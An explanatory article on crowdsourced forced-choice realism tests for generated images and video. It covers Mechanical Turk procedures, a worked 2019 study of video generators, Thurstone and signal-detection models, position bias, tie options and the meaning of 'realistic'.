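# Crowdsourced forced-choice judgements of realism in generated images and video

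## How a crowdsourced realism comparison is run

A crowdsourced realism comparison tests computer-generated images or video. Researchers hire people online, show each of them two images or two short clips, and ask which looks more realistic. The format is called two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) because the person must pick one of the two and has no "tie" or "don't know" option. Researchers combine the choices from many pairs and many people into a percentage, which they report as evidence that one generator's output is more lifelike than another's, or that people can hardly tell a generator's output from the real thing.

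The generators are generative models, programs that learn from a large collection of images or videos and then produce new ones of the same kind. Their makers can also measure the output by computer, typically by comparing statistical features of generated images with those of real ones, but a good score does not guarantee a realistic picture. In the experiments in *Photographic Image Synthesis with Cascaded Refinement Networks* (2017), weak models that were also trained to optimise the measure reached very high scores, but their pictures looked no more realistic. Researchers usually address this by asking people to judge the output, but many studies do not. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016 and found that 44 relied on automatic measures alone. Of the studies that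 did ask people, nearly 70% had them compare clips.

### The platform and its vocabulary

A rater is anyone who gives these judgements, and a crowd worker is a rater recruited through an online platform. For most of the method's history that platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs that opened in late 2005. Kauffman (2026), who once worked on it full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had signed up. Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Studies also recruit raters through other marketplaces. *AbsoluteDegradation* (2026), a comparison of methods for restoring old film, drew some of its raters from Prolific, and *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tried out its generated and human-made clips on 100 people from CloudResearch Connect. But most of the studies that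 shaped the method ran on Mechanical Turk, and its vocabulary is still used.

Employers on Mechanical Turk were called requesters. They posted paid tasks that Amazon called HITs, short for "human intelligence tasks". In a realism test, one task may contain a single pair or, as in *Photographic Image Synthesis with Cascaded Refinement Networks*, a batch of about a hundred. The requester set the price and what Amazon called the "Allotted Time", the longest a worker could keep the task. After the worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. If the requester did neither, Amazon approved it.

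Requesters could also restrict who took a task by requiring particular values for a worker qualification, an attribute of the worker's account such as country of residence or number of past tasks. One qualification that recurs throughout the literature on generated images is the approval rate, which Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* defines as the percentage of a worker's submitted assignments that requesters approved. Amazon held the rate at 100% until a worker had submitted 100 assignments, because a single rejection would otherwise change it too much. Requiring a 95% rate therefore let in complete beginners unless the requester also set a minimum number of approved tasks. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) similarly required a rate over 95% and more than 1,000 completed jobs.

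The other is Masters status, which Amazon gave to workers who had performed well over thousands of tasks. Amazon charged requesters an extra fee for using it, according to its *Selecting eligible workers*.

### One study from start to finish

In *Jointly Trained Image and Video Generation using Residual Vectors*, Dandi, Das and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that their video generators improved on an earlier one, MoCoGAN. MoCoGAN builds a clip from one set of numbers for content, such as whose face it is, which stays fixed throughout, and another for motion, which changes from frame to frame. Dandi and colleagues thought fixed content was too rigid, since even the look of a person's nose varies a little during an expression, so their model RMoCoGAN lets the content change slightly. A second model, RJGAN, doesn't separate content from motion. It starts from one summary frame for the whole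 clip and adds small changes to it at each time step.

They trained the models on two collections of facial expressions. They used 633 videos of 52 people from the MUG database, along with the Oulu-CASIA database, which has 80 people filmed in near-infrared light. The generated clips measured 64 by 64 pixels and lasted less than a second. Generators have improved greatly since then. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers looked at one clip at a time from nine current sources, and only 60.3% of their verdicts on generated clips were correct. The older study is still useful as an example of how such a test works.

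For each comparison, Dandi and colleagues sampled 128 clips at random from each of the two models, then randomly paired each clip from one model with one from the other. Each pair became a task on Mechanical Turk, with the two clips shown side by side in random order, so a worker who always clicked on the left would move the result towards 50% without favouring either model. Five different workers judged each pair, giving 640 votes per comparison. A model's preference score is its share of those votes.

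Only workers with Masters status and a lifetime approval rate of 95% could take part. Masters had completed thousands of tasks, so the loophole for beginners did not matter. Workers first read a title and a short description of what they were about to see. They had two minutes for a pair of videos and one minute for a pair of still images. This limit applied to the whole task, not to how long the items stayed visible. Each task paid a flat $0.03, so the 640 votes in one comparison cost $19.20 before Amazon's fees.

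The team ran two further tests in the same way. One compared a third model, RJVAE, with the Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder, another earlier video generator, using a collection of animated game characters, or sprites, that walk, cast spells and slash. The other compared still faces from RJGAN with those from a plain image generator trained only on individual frames.

| New model | Rival | Material | Preference score | Votes out of 640 |
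|---|---|---|---|---|
| RJGAN | MoCoGAN | MUG faces, video | 67.2% | 430 |
| RMoCoGAN | MoCoGAN | MUG faces, video | 59.1% | 378 |
| RJGAN | MoCoGAN | Near-infrared faces, video | 57.3% | 367 |
| RMoCoGAN | MoCoGAN | Near-infrared faces, video | 54.8% | 351 |
| RJVAE | Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder | Sprites | 57.7% | 369 |
| RJGAN | Image-only generator | MUG faces, stills | 64.5% | 413 |

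The vote counts are calculated from the percentages to show the margins. RJGAN's best result is roughly two votes to one. RMoCoGAN's result on near-infrared faces is 351 to 289, close enough to even that one would want a statistical test before giving it much weight. (The running text of the paper gives 54.7% for this result, a difference of one vote.) RJGAN scored higher than RMoCoGAN on both sets of faces, but raters never compared the two directly, so their ranking depends on how each did against MoCoGAN. The paper's table of results for still faces can also mislead, because it names the loser as MoCoGAN while the text describes the image-only generator.

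This was a typical small study for its time. It was modelled on the user study in *MoCoGAN* (2017), in which three workers judged each of 80 pairs, giving 240 votes per comparison. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* used 500 votes per dataset. *Generating Videos with Scene Dynamics* (2016) was much larger, with over 13,000 opinions from 150 workers, at one cent each, across all its comparisons. Small studies remain common. In *OuroWorld* (2026), 30 volunteers cast 195 votes per question for each comparison with a rival method.

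Dandi and colleagues were unusually thorough in documenting their tasks, and their appendix gives the title, description, time limit and price of every kind. Zhang and colleagues found that many video papers left out how many raters took part, where they came from or what they earned, and that only nine of the 89 described the page the raters saw. Reporting was no better in papers on still images. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 of these in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. Of the 20 that included a human evaluation, only four stated how many ratings each sample received.

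### Two kinds of pair

The study by Dandi and colleagues used a model-versus-model test, in which each pair shows the output of two generators. Neither clip is real, so there is no correct answer, and the result is the share of votes each generator receives. In a real-versus-generated test, one item in each pair is a genuine photograph or recording, so each answer is right or wrong.

*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) contains a well-known real-versus-generated test, in which about 50 workers per algorithm saw a real image and a generated one for a second each and then had to pick the fake. *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (2018) used a video version of the test and collected 1,000 judgements per method. This kind of test gives a fooling rate, the share of generated items that raters take for real, which would be 50% for perfectly realistic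 output. In a test that compares two models with each other, 50% means only that the models tied, and they could both be very realistic or very unrealistic.

A model's results against another model reveal little about how it will do against real footage. *Improving Video Generation for Multi-functional Applications* (2017) tested a new model, iVGAN, against both an older model, TGAN, and real clips, asking workers each time which video looked more realistic. Workers preferred iVGAN to TGAN in 57.6% of trials on golf scenes and 59.7% on airplane scenes. They preferred iVGAN to real clips in 23.3% of golf trials but only 15.4% of airplane trials, so the model did slightly better against TGAN on the scenes where its clips were easier to tell from real ones.

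The same caution applies to the 67.2% for RJGAN. Dandi and colleagues put no real clips into their pairs, and they told workers comparing the face videos that both clips came from deep learning models. The score supports the claim that RJGAN's faces looked better than MoCoGAN's, but it doesn't show whether anyone would mistake them for recordings. As Otani and colleagues point out, an image can win a comparison because it is good or because the baseline is weak.

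Comparing generated output with real footage can be too easy a test when the generator is weak. If raters spot nearly every fake, two models of quite different quality both have fooling rates near zero, and the test cannot separate them. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* addressed this concern in its tests on aerial photographs and maps by pairing real and generated images of different places, to make the fakes harder to pick out. Comparing two models directly avoids the problem and shows whether a new model beats the old one, which is the main thing a paper proposing a new model needs to establish.

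### Choices that could have moved the scores

A preference score depends on how the comparison is set up as well as on which two models are compared. Researchers first choose which clips to include. Dandi and colleagues used random output, so failures counted along with successes, whereas a hand-picked set would have measured each model at its best. *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the researchers fixed the random seed in advance and used the first clip the model produced for each prompt.

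Pairing clips at random also adds noise. Dandi and colleagues did this, so a worker might see one person smiling on the left and another looking disgusted on the right, and could prefer a face or an expression without meaning to. Over 128 random pairs, this should not favour either side systematically. *OuroWorld* removes this source of variation by showing the same scene in both clips of a pair. An exact match was hardly possible in 2019 because models like RJGAN and MoCoGAN generate their own faces from random numbers.

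The comparison model raises a more serious doubt about the sprites result. The code for the Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder was not public, so Dandi and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description, which omitted the optimiser settings, batch size and length of training. For these they used the same values as for their own model. That is even-handed, but values that suit one model may not suit the other, so some of the 57.7% could reflect a rebuilt model that performed worse than the original.

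The wording of the question, the time available and the size of the picture can also affect workers' judgements. For the sprites, workers saw the frames laid out in a row instead of a moving clip, because the videos were so short and the hand movements so slight. The selection of workers matters too. In a pilot by Otani and colleagues, loosely screened workers rated the same generated pictures as clearly more realistic than Masters did, so the workers used by Dandi and colleagues were probably fairly critical.

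They report no practice round and no check pairs, which have an obvious answer and so expose raters who are not paying attention. That left Masters status and the approval rate to screen out such raters. They also do not report how many different people took part. Five different workers judged each pair, but the published settings allowed the same five to judge all 128 pairs, and 640 votes from five people are much weaker evidence about people in general than 640 votes from a hundred. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* guarded against this by limiting each person to one session.

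## Forced choice and the other ways to ask

RJGAN won 67.2% of the votes against MoCoGAN, but that does not directly show how much better its faces looked. Estimating that requires a model of how raters choose. Psychologists have had one for almost a century, and it also explains why the same people can produce quite different percentages for the same pictures when researchers change the form of the question.

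The two items in a 2AFC test can appear side by side or one after the other. Psychologists call the second arrangement two-interval forced choice. Researchers can instead show a single item and ask whether it is real or generated, let raters answer that they see no difference, or ask for a score on a scale.

### From votes to distances

The standard account comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair of weights or handwriting samples more than once. He reasoned that the impression an item makes varies around an average, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment.

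Suppose clips from model A make an average impression of realism μA, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of σA, while clips from model B have μB and σB. If the impressions follow a bell curve and vary independently, the chance that a rater picks A is:

P(A chosen) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point x standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The top of the fraction is the gap between the models, and the bottom combines the variation in both impressions. With more variation, the worse model wins a vote by luck more often.

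Inverting the formula converts a vote share into a gap between the two models. Thurstone's simplest version assumes that impressions of both models vary equally. The gap, in standard deviations of a single impression, is then √2 times the x at which Φ(x) equals the preference score. RJGAN's 67.2% gives an x of 0.445 and a gap of 0.63. RMoCoGAN's 54.8% on near-infrared faces gives a gap of only 0.17.

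The same change in the percentage of raters who pick one model means a larger change in distance when the percentage is closer to 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 59% adds 0.32 standard deviations, while going from 90% to 99% adds 1.48. If every rater picks the same model, the formula gives an infinite distance. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) therefore advises researchers to compare items similar enough that raters sometimes disagree.

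Distances also give an estimate for pairs that nobody tested. On the MUG faces, RJGAN was 0.63 ahead of MoCoGAN and RMoCoGAN was 0.33 ahead of it, so RJGAN should get about 59% of the votes against RMoCoGAN. But this works only if raters judge every pair by the same criterion. As Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note, people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when they judge each pair on a different aspect of the picture.

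The unit of distance also depends on the study. Dandi and colleagues paired clips at random, so the standard deviation reflects differences between clips as well as changes in raters' impressions. If both models' output had been twice as uneven, with the same gap between their averages, RJGAN's 67.2% would have fallen to about 59%.

Thurstone knew that his assumptions could fail. A rater's impressions of two items are not always independent, because a generous mood can improve both and a very good item can make its neighbour look worse. He expected these effects to be slight for complex material like handwriting and children's drawings, and they are probably slight for photographs too. He was more cautious about pooling different people's judgements, which he thought safe only if the group was not divided by prejudices about particular features. A pooled score of 50% could mean that two models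 look equally real to everyone, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other.

### Judging one item at a time

Signal detection theory applies the same idea of noisy impressions to tasks such as spotting a faint light. In a test of generated images, the "signal" is whatever makes a picture look artificial. Generated pictures look more artificial than real ones on average, though the two groups overlap. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, raters cannot tell real pictures from generated ones.

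When raters see one real and one generated item together, they can pick the one that looks more artificial. If they see only one item, they have to decide how artificial it must look before they call it generated. Psychologists call this threshold the criterion, and two people who are equally good at spotting generated items can set it differently. According to *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015), this is why most laboratories prefer forced choice.

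The table shows the theory's predictions for raters with a d′ of 1 when half the items are real. The reluctant rater's criterion is one standard deviation above the neutral rater's, and the suspicious rater's is one standard deviation below.

| Test and rater | Generated items identified | Real items identified | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item, neutral | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Single item, reluctant to answer "generated" | 31% | 93% | 62% |
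| Single item, quick to answer "generated" | 93% | 31% | 62% |
| Pair, no preference for either side | – | – | 76% |

The fooling rate varies much more than the overall score. The neutral rater mistakes 31% of generated items for real, the reluctant one 69% and the suspicious one 7%, although all three are equally good at telling real items from generated ones. A study could therefore report a high fooling rate because its generator is good or because its instructions made people hesitant to call anything fake.

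Researchers can correct for this if they record answers to real and generated items separately. They use the inverse of Φ to convert the share of each that raters called "generated" into standard deviations, then subtract the value for real items from the value for generated ones. The reluctant rater called 31% of generated items and 7% of real ones "generated", which gives −0.5 and −1.5, a difference of 1. The neutral rater's 69% and 31% give 0.5 and −0.5, also a difference of 1. Researchers cannot correct a published fooling rate this way without the error rate on real items.

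Single-item tests have advantages too. Someone who sees no difference can still get about half of all pairs right by guessing, which makes forced-choice results harder to interpret when differences are faint. Lesmes and colleagues cite earlier work in which, for the same number of trials, estimates of the faintest detectable signal varied only 25–50% as much with yes/no questions as with forced choice. They add that inexperienced observers often find yes/no questions more comfortable when the signal is weak.

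The term "2AFC" causes some confusion because some researchers use it for any question with two possible answers. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) call their test a "two alternative forced choice task", although participants saw one image at a time, as in HYPE∞, the earlier benchmark whose design the test followed. Psychologists sometimes also use the term for tasks such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word. *Laws of concatenated perception*, a study of how earlier images affect later judgements, calls a task with one item and two answers "one-alternative forced-choice", which is clearer.

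A neutral rater with a d′ of 1 gets 69% of single items right and 76% of pairs. A reader who compares two papers and takes both scores for 2AFC results might conclude that one generator was more convincing, when both papers could have used the same pictures. The rater would need a d′ of 1.41 to score 76% on single items.

Even this conversion is approximate, because it assumes that raters compare their two impressions without losing any information. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested this assumption for items shown one after the other by comparing forced choice with two successive yes/no judgements that used the same timing. The results did not fit the standard model. The 76% is best read as what theory predicts for an ideal comparison, and it is safer not to convert published scores between formats at all.

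### Favouring a side and guessing

Forced choice removes the private threshold but not every bias. People may lean towards the item on the left or the one they saw first. Yeshurun and colleagues re-analysed 17 earlier experiments from three laboratories and found little support for the common claim that two-interval forced choice is unbiased. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) likewise concludes in its abstract, from published data, that order effects are strong and common.

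Side-by-side tests in a laboratory can appear less biased. In the data for *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, the bias towards one side averaged −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so biases to the left and right nearly cancelled out.

Online studies don't guarantee such a balance. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) analysed 52,043 comparisons of image quality that 342 people made over the internet. Some workers had a position bias and chose the same side almost every time. For the reference image the researchers examined most closely, the most biased workers had always answered left. The researchers then discovered that the page selected the left button by default, so a lazy worker could submit an answer without choosing.

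The usual remedy is to randomise the sides, as Dandi and colleagues did. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators on human preferences, randomised the positions for every pair and discarded raters who nearly always chose the same side. Even with random sides, the bias shrinks the measured difference. If a fifth of the votes came from people who always clicked left, a true preference score of 67.2% would be measured as about 63.8%.

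In a real-versus-generated test, the same bias lowers accuracy. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1 is looking for the fake and favours the left-hand item by one standard deviation. This rater finds the fake 92% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The average is 71%, compared with 76% for a rater with no side bias. That loss is smaller than the seven points lost to a criterion shift of the same size on single items. Researchers can also detect the side bias by comparing accuracy for the two positions.

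Researchers disagree about where these biases come from. People may need less evidence to choose one position than the other, or they may sometimes see no difference and guess, more often in favour of one position. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) develops the guessing explanation by adding a zone of indifference around zero, in which the two impressions are too close to tell apart. According to *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), both explanations fit ordinary 2AFC data equally well but lead to different estimates of how well people can see. Researchers have to let people report that they are undecided to find out which explanation is right, and data collected this way supported guessing.

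### Whether to allow a tie

Forced choice was not always the norm. Gustav Fechner, who founded the scientific measurement of perception in the 19th century, widely used a third answer for items that seemed equal. According to García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, the practice faded after signal detection theory arrived. They recommend bringing it back, pointing out that researchers who use 2AFC often tell people to guess when the items look equal, and so admit that people sometimes see no difference. In their simulations, the three-answer format gave more accurate estimates of what people perceived.

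Thurstone's law covers experiments that allow no "equal" judgements, and it assumes that even the smallest difference in impressions settles the choice. He wrote that this was probably not quite true of very small differences, but thought the effect minor enough to ignore.

Many people use a tie option when they have one. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to compare clips of generated music, and offered a tie so that nobody would have to choose at random. Ties made up 25% of the answers about fidelity and 19% of those about musicality. *TODO* (2024) found that 29.4% of votes on chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena were ties. The share for images could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be negligible when two generators are close.

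Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk nevertheless recommend 2AFC without ties. They argue that a third answer makes the analysis harder because the statistical model has more quantities to estimate and usually needs more data. Judges might also use ties to avoid difficult choices. *GenArena* (2026) tested this with AI models as judges of generated images. Given a tie option, the AI judge declared a tie in nearly 40% of the cases where people had seen a clear winner. When it had to choose, its accuracy on those cases rose to 83.9%. Crowd workers might be similarly tempted, since a tie pays as much as a careful choice, but the experiment did not test people.

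Researchers who allow ties must decide what to do with them. The music researchers threw them out, and so discarded a quarter of their fidelity answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also discards ties, on the grounds that they contain no information about which model is better. *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video with several shots, counts each tie as half a win for each side when it ranks the generators.

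These choices can change the headline figure. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 45 prefer model A, 30 prefer model B and 25 see no difference:

| Procedure | Preference score of model A |
|---|---|
| Tie allowed, ties discarded | 60% |
| Tie allowed, half a vote to each model | 57.5% |
| Forced choice, guesses split evenly | 57.5% on average |
| Forced choice, A always on the left, undecided raters all click left | 70% |

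Counting a tie as half a vote gives the same score as forced choice with fair guessing, but without the noise from the guesses. Discarding ties makes A look stronger, because it leaves out everyone who saw no difference. The last row shows why randomising the sides matters more than how ties are counted.

A forced-choice score also doesn't show how many people were guessing. The 57.5% in the table could equally come from 15 people who all preferred A and 85 who saw no difference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) describes a related problem with programs that learn from people's choices. If people choose at random between equally good answers, the program mismeasures how strong their preferences are. Forced choice with random sides is adequate if a study is only meant to find out which of two models looks better. If the size of the difference matters, it makes more sense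 to offer a tie and publish the number of ties along with the votes.

### Scores instead of choices

Raters can also give each item a score. In *RAISE*, Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul (2025) asked 47 people to rate the realness of images, one at a time, from 0 to 100. The set contained 120 photographs and 480 images from Stable Diffusion v1.5, already an old generator by then. The scale had five labels, from "Bad" to "Excellent", and participants first practised on five images that roughly matched them. Each person rated 300 images over two sessions, for a total of 14,100 ratings.

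After excluding three unreliable raters, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the photographs averaged 76.56 and the generated images 60.98. The two groups overlapped a good deal. Only 5.6% of the generated images ranked in the top tenth of all images, but they outnumbered the photographs four to one, so they made up 27 of the 60 highest-rated pictures. The averages are a poor guide to the generator's typical output, because the researchers hand-picked its images to cover a wide range of realness.

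A paired test could have shown how often people preferred a photograph to a generated image, but it would not so easily have given each of the 600 pictures its own score. The photographs averaged 76.56 on the scale, so it would be a mistake to treat 100 as the score for perfect realism.

Scores are hard to compare because people use the scale differently. Otani and colleagues found that a fair number of their raters gave average scores far above or below everyone else's, but judged that the overall effect on their data was not severe. A strict rater who takes ten points off every picture will lower the average of whichever model they see more of. In a paired test, the same rater would take ten points off both items, so their choice wouldn't change.

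A person's rating scale can also drift from day to day. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk report that the makers of LIVE, a well-known collection of image-quality ratings, tested one type of distortion per session, got a different scale in each of the seven sessions, and had to run eight more experiments to align them. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem and, according to research that Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite, generally detect smaller differences with less error. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, make the same case for listening tests and add that comparisons are less tiring.

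The main argument for scores is that they do not depend on a rival model. RJGAN's 67.2% is relative to MoCoGAN, so anyone who wants to compare a later model with RJGAN must run a new test or rely on a chain of distances. Scores from different years can in principle be compared directly, provided the raters and instructions are similar. Researchers could check this by including some of the same photographs each time and seeing whether their scores remain stable.

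Scores also show when both models fail. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video with sound, has raters compare pairs to judge which voice sounds more natural, but has them grade text in the picture as good, OK or poor. If two models both produced gibberish, a comparison might end in a tie and hide that both had failed.

When there are many models, rating each one takes less work than comparing them in pairs. *Video-Bench* (2025) points out that ranking N models takes N evaluations with ratings but N(N − 1)/2 if every model is compared with every other, though ratings may miss subtle differences. The 14 generators in *MSBench* form 91 possible pairs, so its 600 judgements would average fewer than seven per pair. Researchers can skip some pairs, especially those with an obvious winner, but the ranking then depends more on the statistical model.

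Pairs also work best when both items show the same scene, which limits what the results can cover. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), which presents a collection of compressed videos, compared only clips made from the same original. The scores ranked the versions of each video but could not be compared across videos, so the study also collected ratings.

Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *DISRQAD* with 14,000 images that AI models had enlarged from small originals. In a pilot on 50 images, with at least 20 judgements for every image or pair, they tested two kinds of rating against paired choices. Ratings of an image on its own matched the choices more closely than ratings made with the original alongside, so they used the simpler method for the full collection. They warn that a pilot of this size cannot show that this method is better in general.

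The cost problem disappears in a study like the one by Dandi and colleagues, because two models form only one pairing. Researchers comparing one new generator with one old one have little reason to give up forced choice, which is the easier and more sensitive test.

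## What "more realistic" means and how the question is worded

A forced choice records which clip a rater picked, but not what the rater was looking for. The question "Which looks more realistic?" seems clear for two videos of a face but much less clear for two cartoon characters, and even with photographs people can interpret "realistic" in several ways.

### Several meanings in one word

A picture can be realistic because it looks as if a camera took it, or because what it shows could happen in the world, and it can easily have one of these qualities without the other. In March 2023, a generated image of Pope Francis in what appeared to be a designer puffer jacket went viral. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an image that looks realistic at first glance, though the scene itself was unlikely.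 A simple drawing of a man at a bus stop shows something that could easily happen but doesn't look like a photograph.

People who build generators often also use "realistic" to mean that the output resembles the model's training data. Raters may choose the sharper picture, or the one they like better. Neither sharpness nor beauty is a good guide to realism, because real photographs often have out-of-focus backgrounds, motion blur or grain from dim light, and many, such as most holiday snapshots, are not beautiful.

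Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images*, tried to measure how much some of these meanings matter. In a laboratory, 30 participants scored 6,049 generated images from 1 to 5 on technical quality, on what the researchers call rationality, and on overall naturalness. Technical quality covers brightness, contrast, detail, blur and artefacts such as meaningless objects. Rationality includes whether the scene could exist, whether its layout is logical and whether the objects in it are related. A weighted sum of the two scores reproduced the overall score very closely:

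naturalness ≈ 0.145 × technical quality + 0.769 × rationality

Rationality has about five times the weight of technical quality. In one example, people found a blurred picture more natural than others with richer detail.

The weights are weaker evidence than they seem. The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.97 with overall naturalness, but simply adding the two scores gave 0.96, because images that did well on one usually did well on the other. The same people also gave all three scores, so liking an image could have led them to raise each one. The study's definition of rationality also includes "harmonious and pleasing colors", so it partly covers beauty.

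Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used a different collection, in which 25 people had scored 2,400 generated images for authenticity, meaning whether they seemed natural or AI-generated. Some of the models they trained to predict these scores succeeded mainly by tracking image quality. They also set aside 1,033 images because the prompts had called for illustrations, art or imaginary subjects, so the images were not meant to look real. Raters had scored those images only slightly lower than the rest, averaging 2.18 against 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap would probably have been wider if everyone had taken the question to be about photographs. Some raters probably judged illustrations by the standards of illustration, although both averages were low enough to leave limited room for a difference.

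### Realistic compared with what?

*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives a fairly clean answer, in theory, to the problem with cartoons. It calls an item realistic if it could plausibly have come from a particular source, P, so nobody can say how realistic an item is without first specifying P. P might be all natural photographs, or it might be MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An MNIST digit is unrealistic as a natural photograph but perfectly realistic as a member of MNIST.

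An item's probability under P does not measure how realistic it is. Suppose P is the distribution over long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads very slightly more often than tails. The most probable series is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect that something was wrong. Similarly, statistical models of natural photographs generally give a high probability to a blank image of one colour, which no one would take for a snapshot.

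Theis proposes a measure that compares two lengths:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down x using the best code for items from P, and K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. The two are usually close for a genuine sample from P. A large U means that x has some simple explanation other than P. For example, any sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes 1,000 bits to write down with this code. If the tosses are all heads, a program of a few dozen bits can print them, so U is over 900. A typical mix of heads and tails has no such short program, so its U is near zero.

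No program can calculate K(x) in general, so nobody can run this test exactly, but it is a useful way to think about raters. Theis argues that people who see a stream of images resemble a version of U that receives several items at once. If a generator always produced the same excellent face, a rater would find nothing wrong with it the first time but would notice the repetition over twenty pairs. A preference score can therefore depend on how many pairs each worker judges. A generator that only reproduced its training images would also count as realistic by this definition. It would presumably do well with crowd workers too, since they cannot tell that the images are copies.

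U also detects irregularities that no human would see. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), a paper on data compression, uses this strictness to argue that output which satisfies every test a computer could run must also satisfy a weaker judge, such as a person. The guarantee applies to averages as the data grow longer and longer, so it does not certify any particular picture. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) describes a similar requirement that whole batches of output match the source in a vast range of properties a program could check. A crowdsourced test is far less demanding, since the output only has to convince the particular people who look at it.

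### Realism as performance

Kamali and colleagues define a generated image's photorealism by how poorly people distinguish it from real photographs, so an image that people cannot tell from a photograph is fully photorealistic. They applied this definition in an online experiment with 450 generated images, 149 photographs and more than 50,000 participants.

They prefer it to asking for opinions, and quote earlier studies that asked questions such as "Is the image photorealistic?" and "Could these images be taken with a camera?" The answers are subjective and partly speculative, and may also suffer from demand characteristics, which are hints that lead people to give the answer they think the researchers want. Opinions also don't show whether people can tell real images from fakes, because someone could sincerely call a picture photorealistic and still pick it out as the fake.

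The definition requires real and generated items that differ in little except their origin. If all the photographs showed news events and all the fakes showed cats, participants could soon get every answer right from the subject alone, without judging realism. Kamali and colleagues reduced this risk by generating scenes similar to those in their photographs. They generated over 3,000 images and kept those that did not look fake at first glance, so their results apply to the generators' more convincing output.

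Accuracy alone doesn't show which feature led people to identify an image as generated. The researchers sort the possible faults into five kinds: impossible anatomy, stylistic flaws such as shiny or plastic textures, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and scenes that clash with social norms. Plastic-looking skin makes an image look less like a photograph, while a breach of social norms makes the scene less plausible. Both lower the image's photorealism if people notice them.

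This definition doesn't help in a model-versus-model test, which has no right answers. Researchers who run such tests have to state what they mean by "realistic" or let the raters decide what it means.

### Three task sheets

Dandi and colleagues did some of each. They wrote three task sheets, one for both sets of face videos, one for still faces and one for the sprites:

| Material | Told workers that both items were generated? | Explanation of "realistic" |
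|---|---|---|
| Face videos | Yes, by models trained on real videos | None |
| Still faces | Yes | None |
| Sprites | No | The action is identifiable and the character's appearance stays the same |

Telling workers that both faces are generated keeps them from assuming that one clip is genuine. A worker who assumes this may just look for the fake and decide on a single giveaway, such as a warped ear, without weighing up the rest. The statement could also make people look harder for flaws in both models' faces, which could hurt the model whose flaws are easier to spot. Every worker who compared faces was told this, so the results cannot show whether it made a difference.

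Leaving "realistic" undefined was reasonable for ordinary faces, because everyone knows what a face looks like. The meaning is less clear for the near-infrared videos, because few people know how skin looks in that light and the task description did not mention it. Some workers may have preferred whichever clip looked more like ordinary footage. Preference scores were closer to 50% on these videos, as one would expect if workers were unsure what counted as realistic. But the models' scores on an automatic measure of video quality were also closer together there, so the models may have differed less.

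The sprites have no real-world counterpart. The collection includes six versions each of the characters' skin colour, tops, trousers and hairstyles, and shows every action from three angles. In Theis's terms, P is this collection, and a realistic sprite is one that could pass for part of it. The workers had presumably never seen the collection, so Dandi and colleagues described it to them. In the title, they asked which video looked more realistic "considering the dataset description provided", and in the description they explained that in a realistic video "the action performed is identifiable and the character's appearance doesn't change".

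This is a sensible standard, but it leaves out most of what makes a sprite typical of the collection. A character could meet both conditions while wearing trousers in a colour that no original has, or bending an arm in a way that no original does. Showing workers a few original sprites above each pair would have made it much clearer what to look for, and they would still have had to choose between two generated clips.

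### Could the description decide the winner?

A description that names the criteria may determine the result in advance. The argument for naming them is that raters cannot judge sprites without a standard, so if the researchers do not supply one, each worker has to invent it. This is hard to dispute for sprites, but the argument is much weaker for faces.

A short description also has to leave things out, and the people who decide what to include built one of the competing models. They may already know what their model does well.

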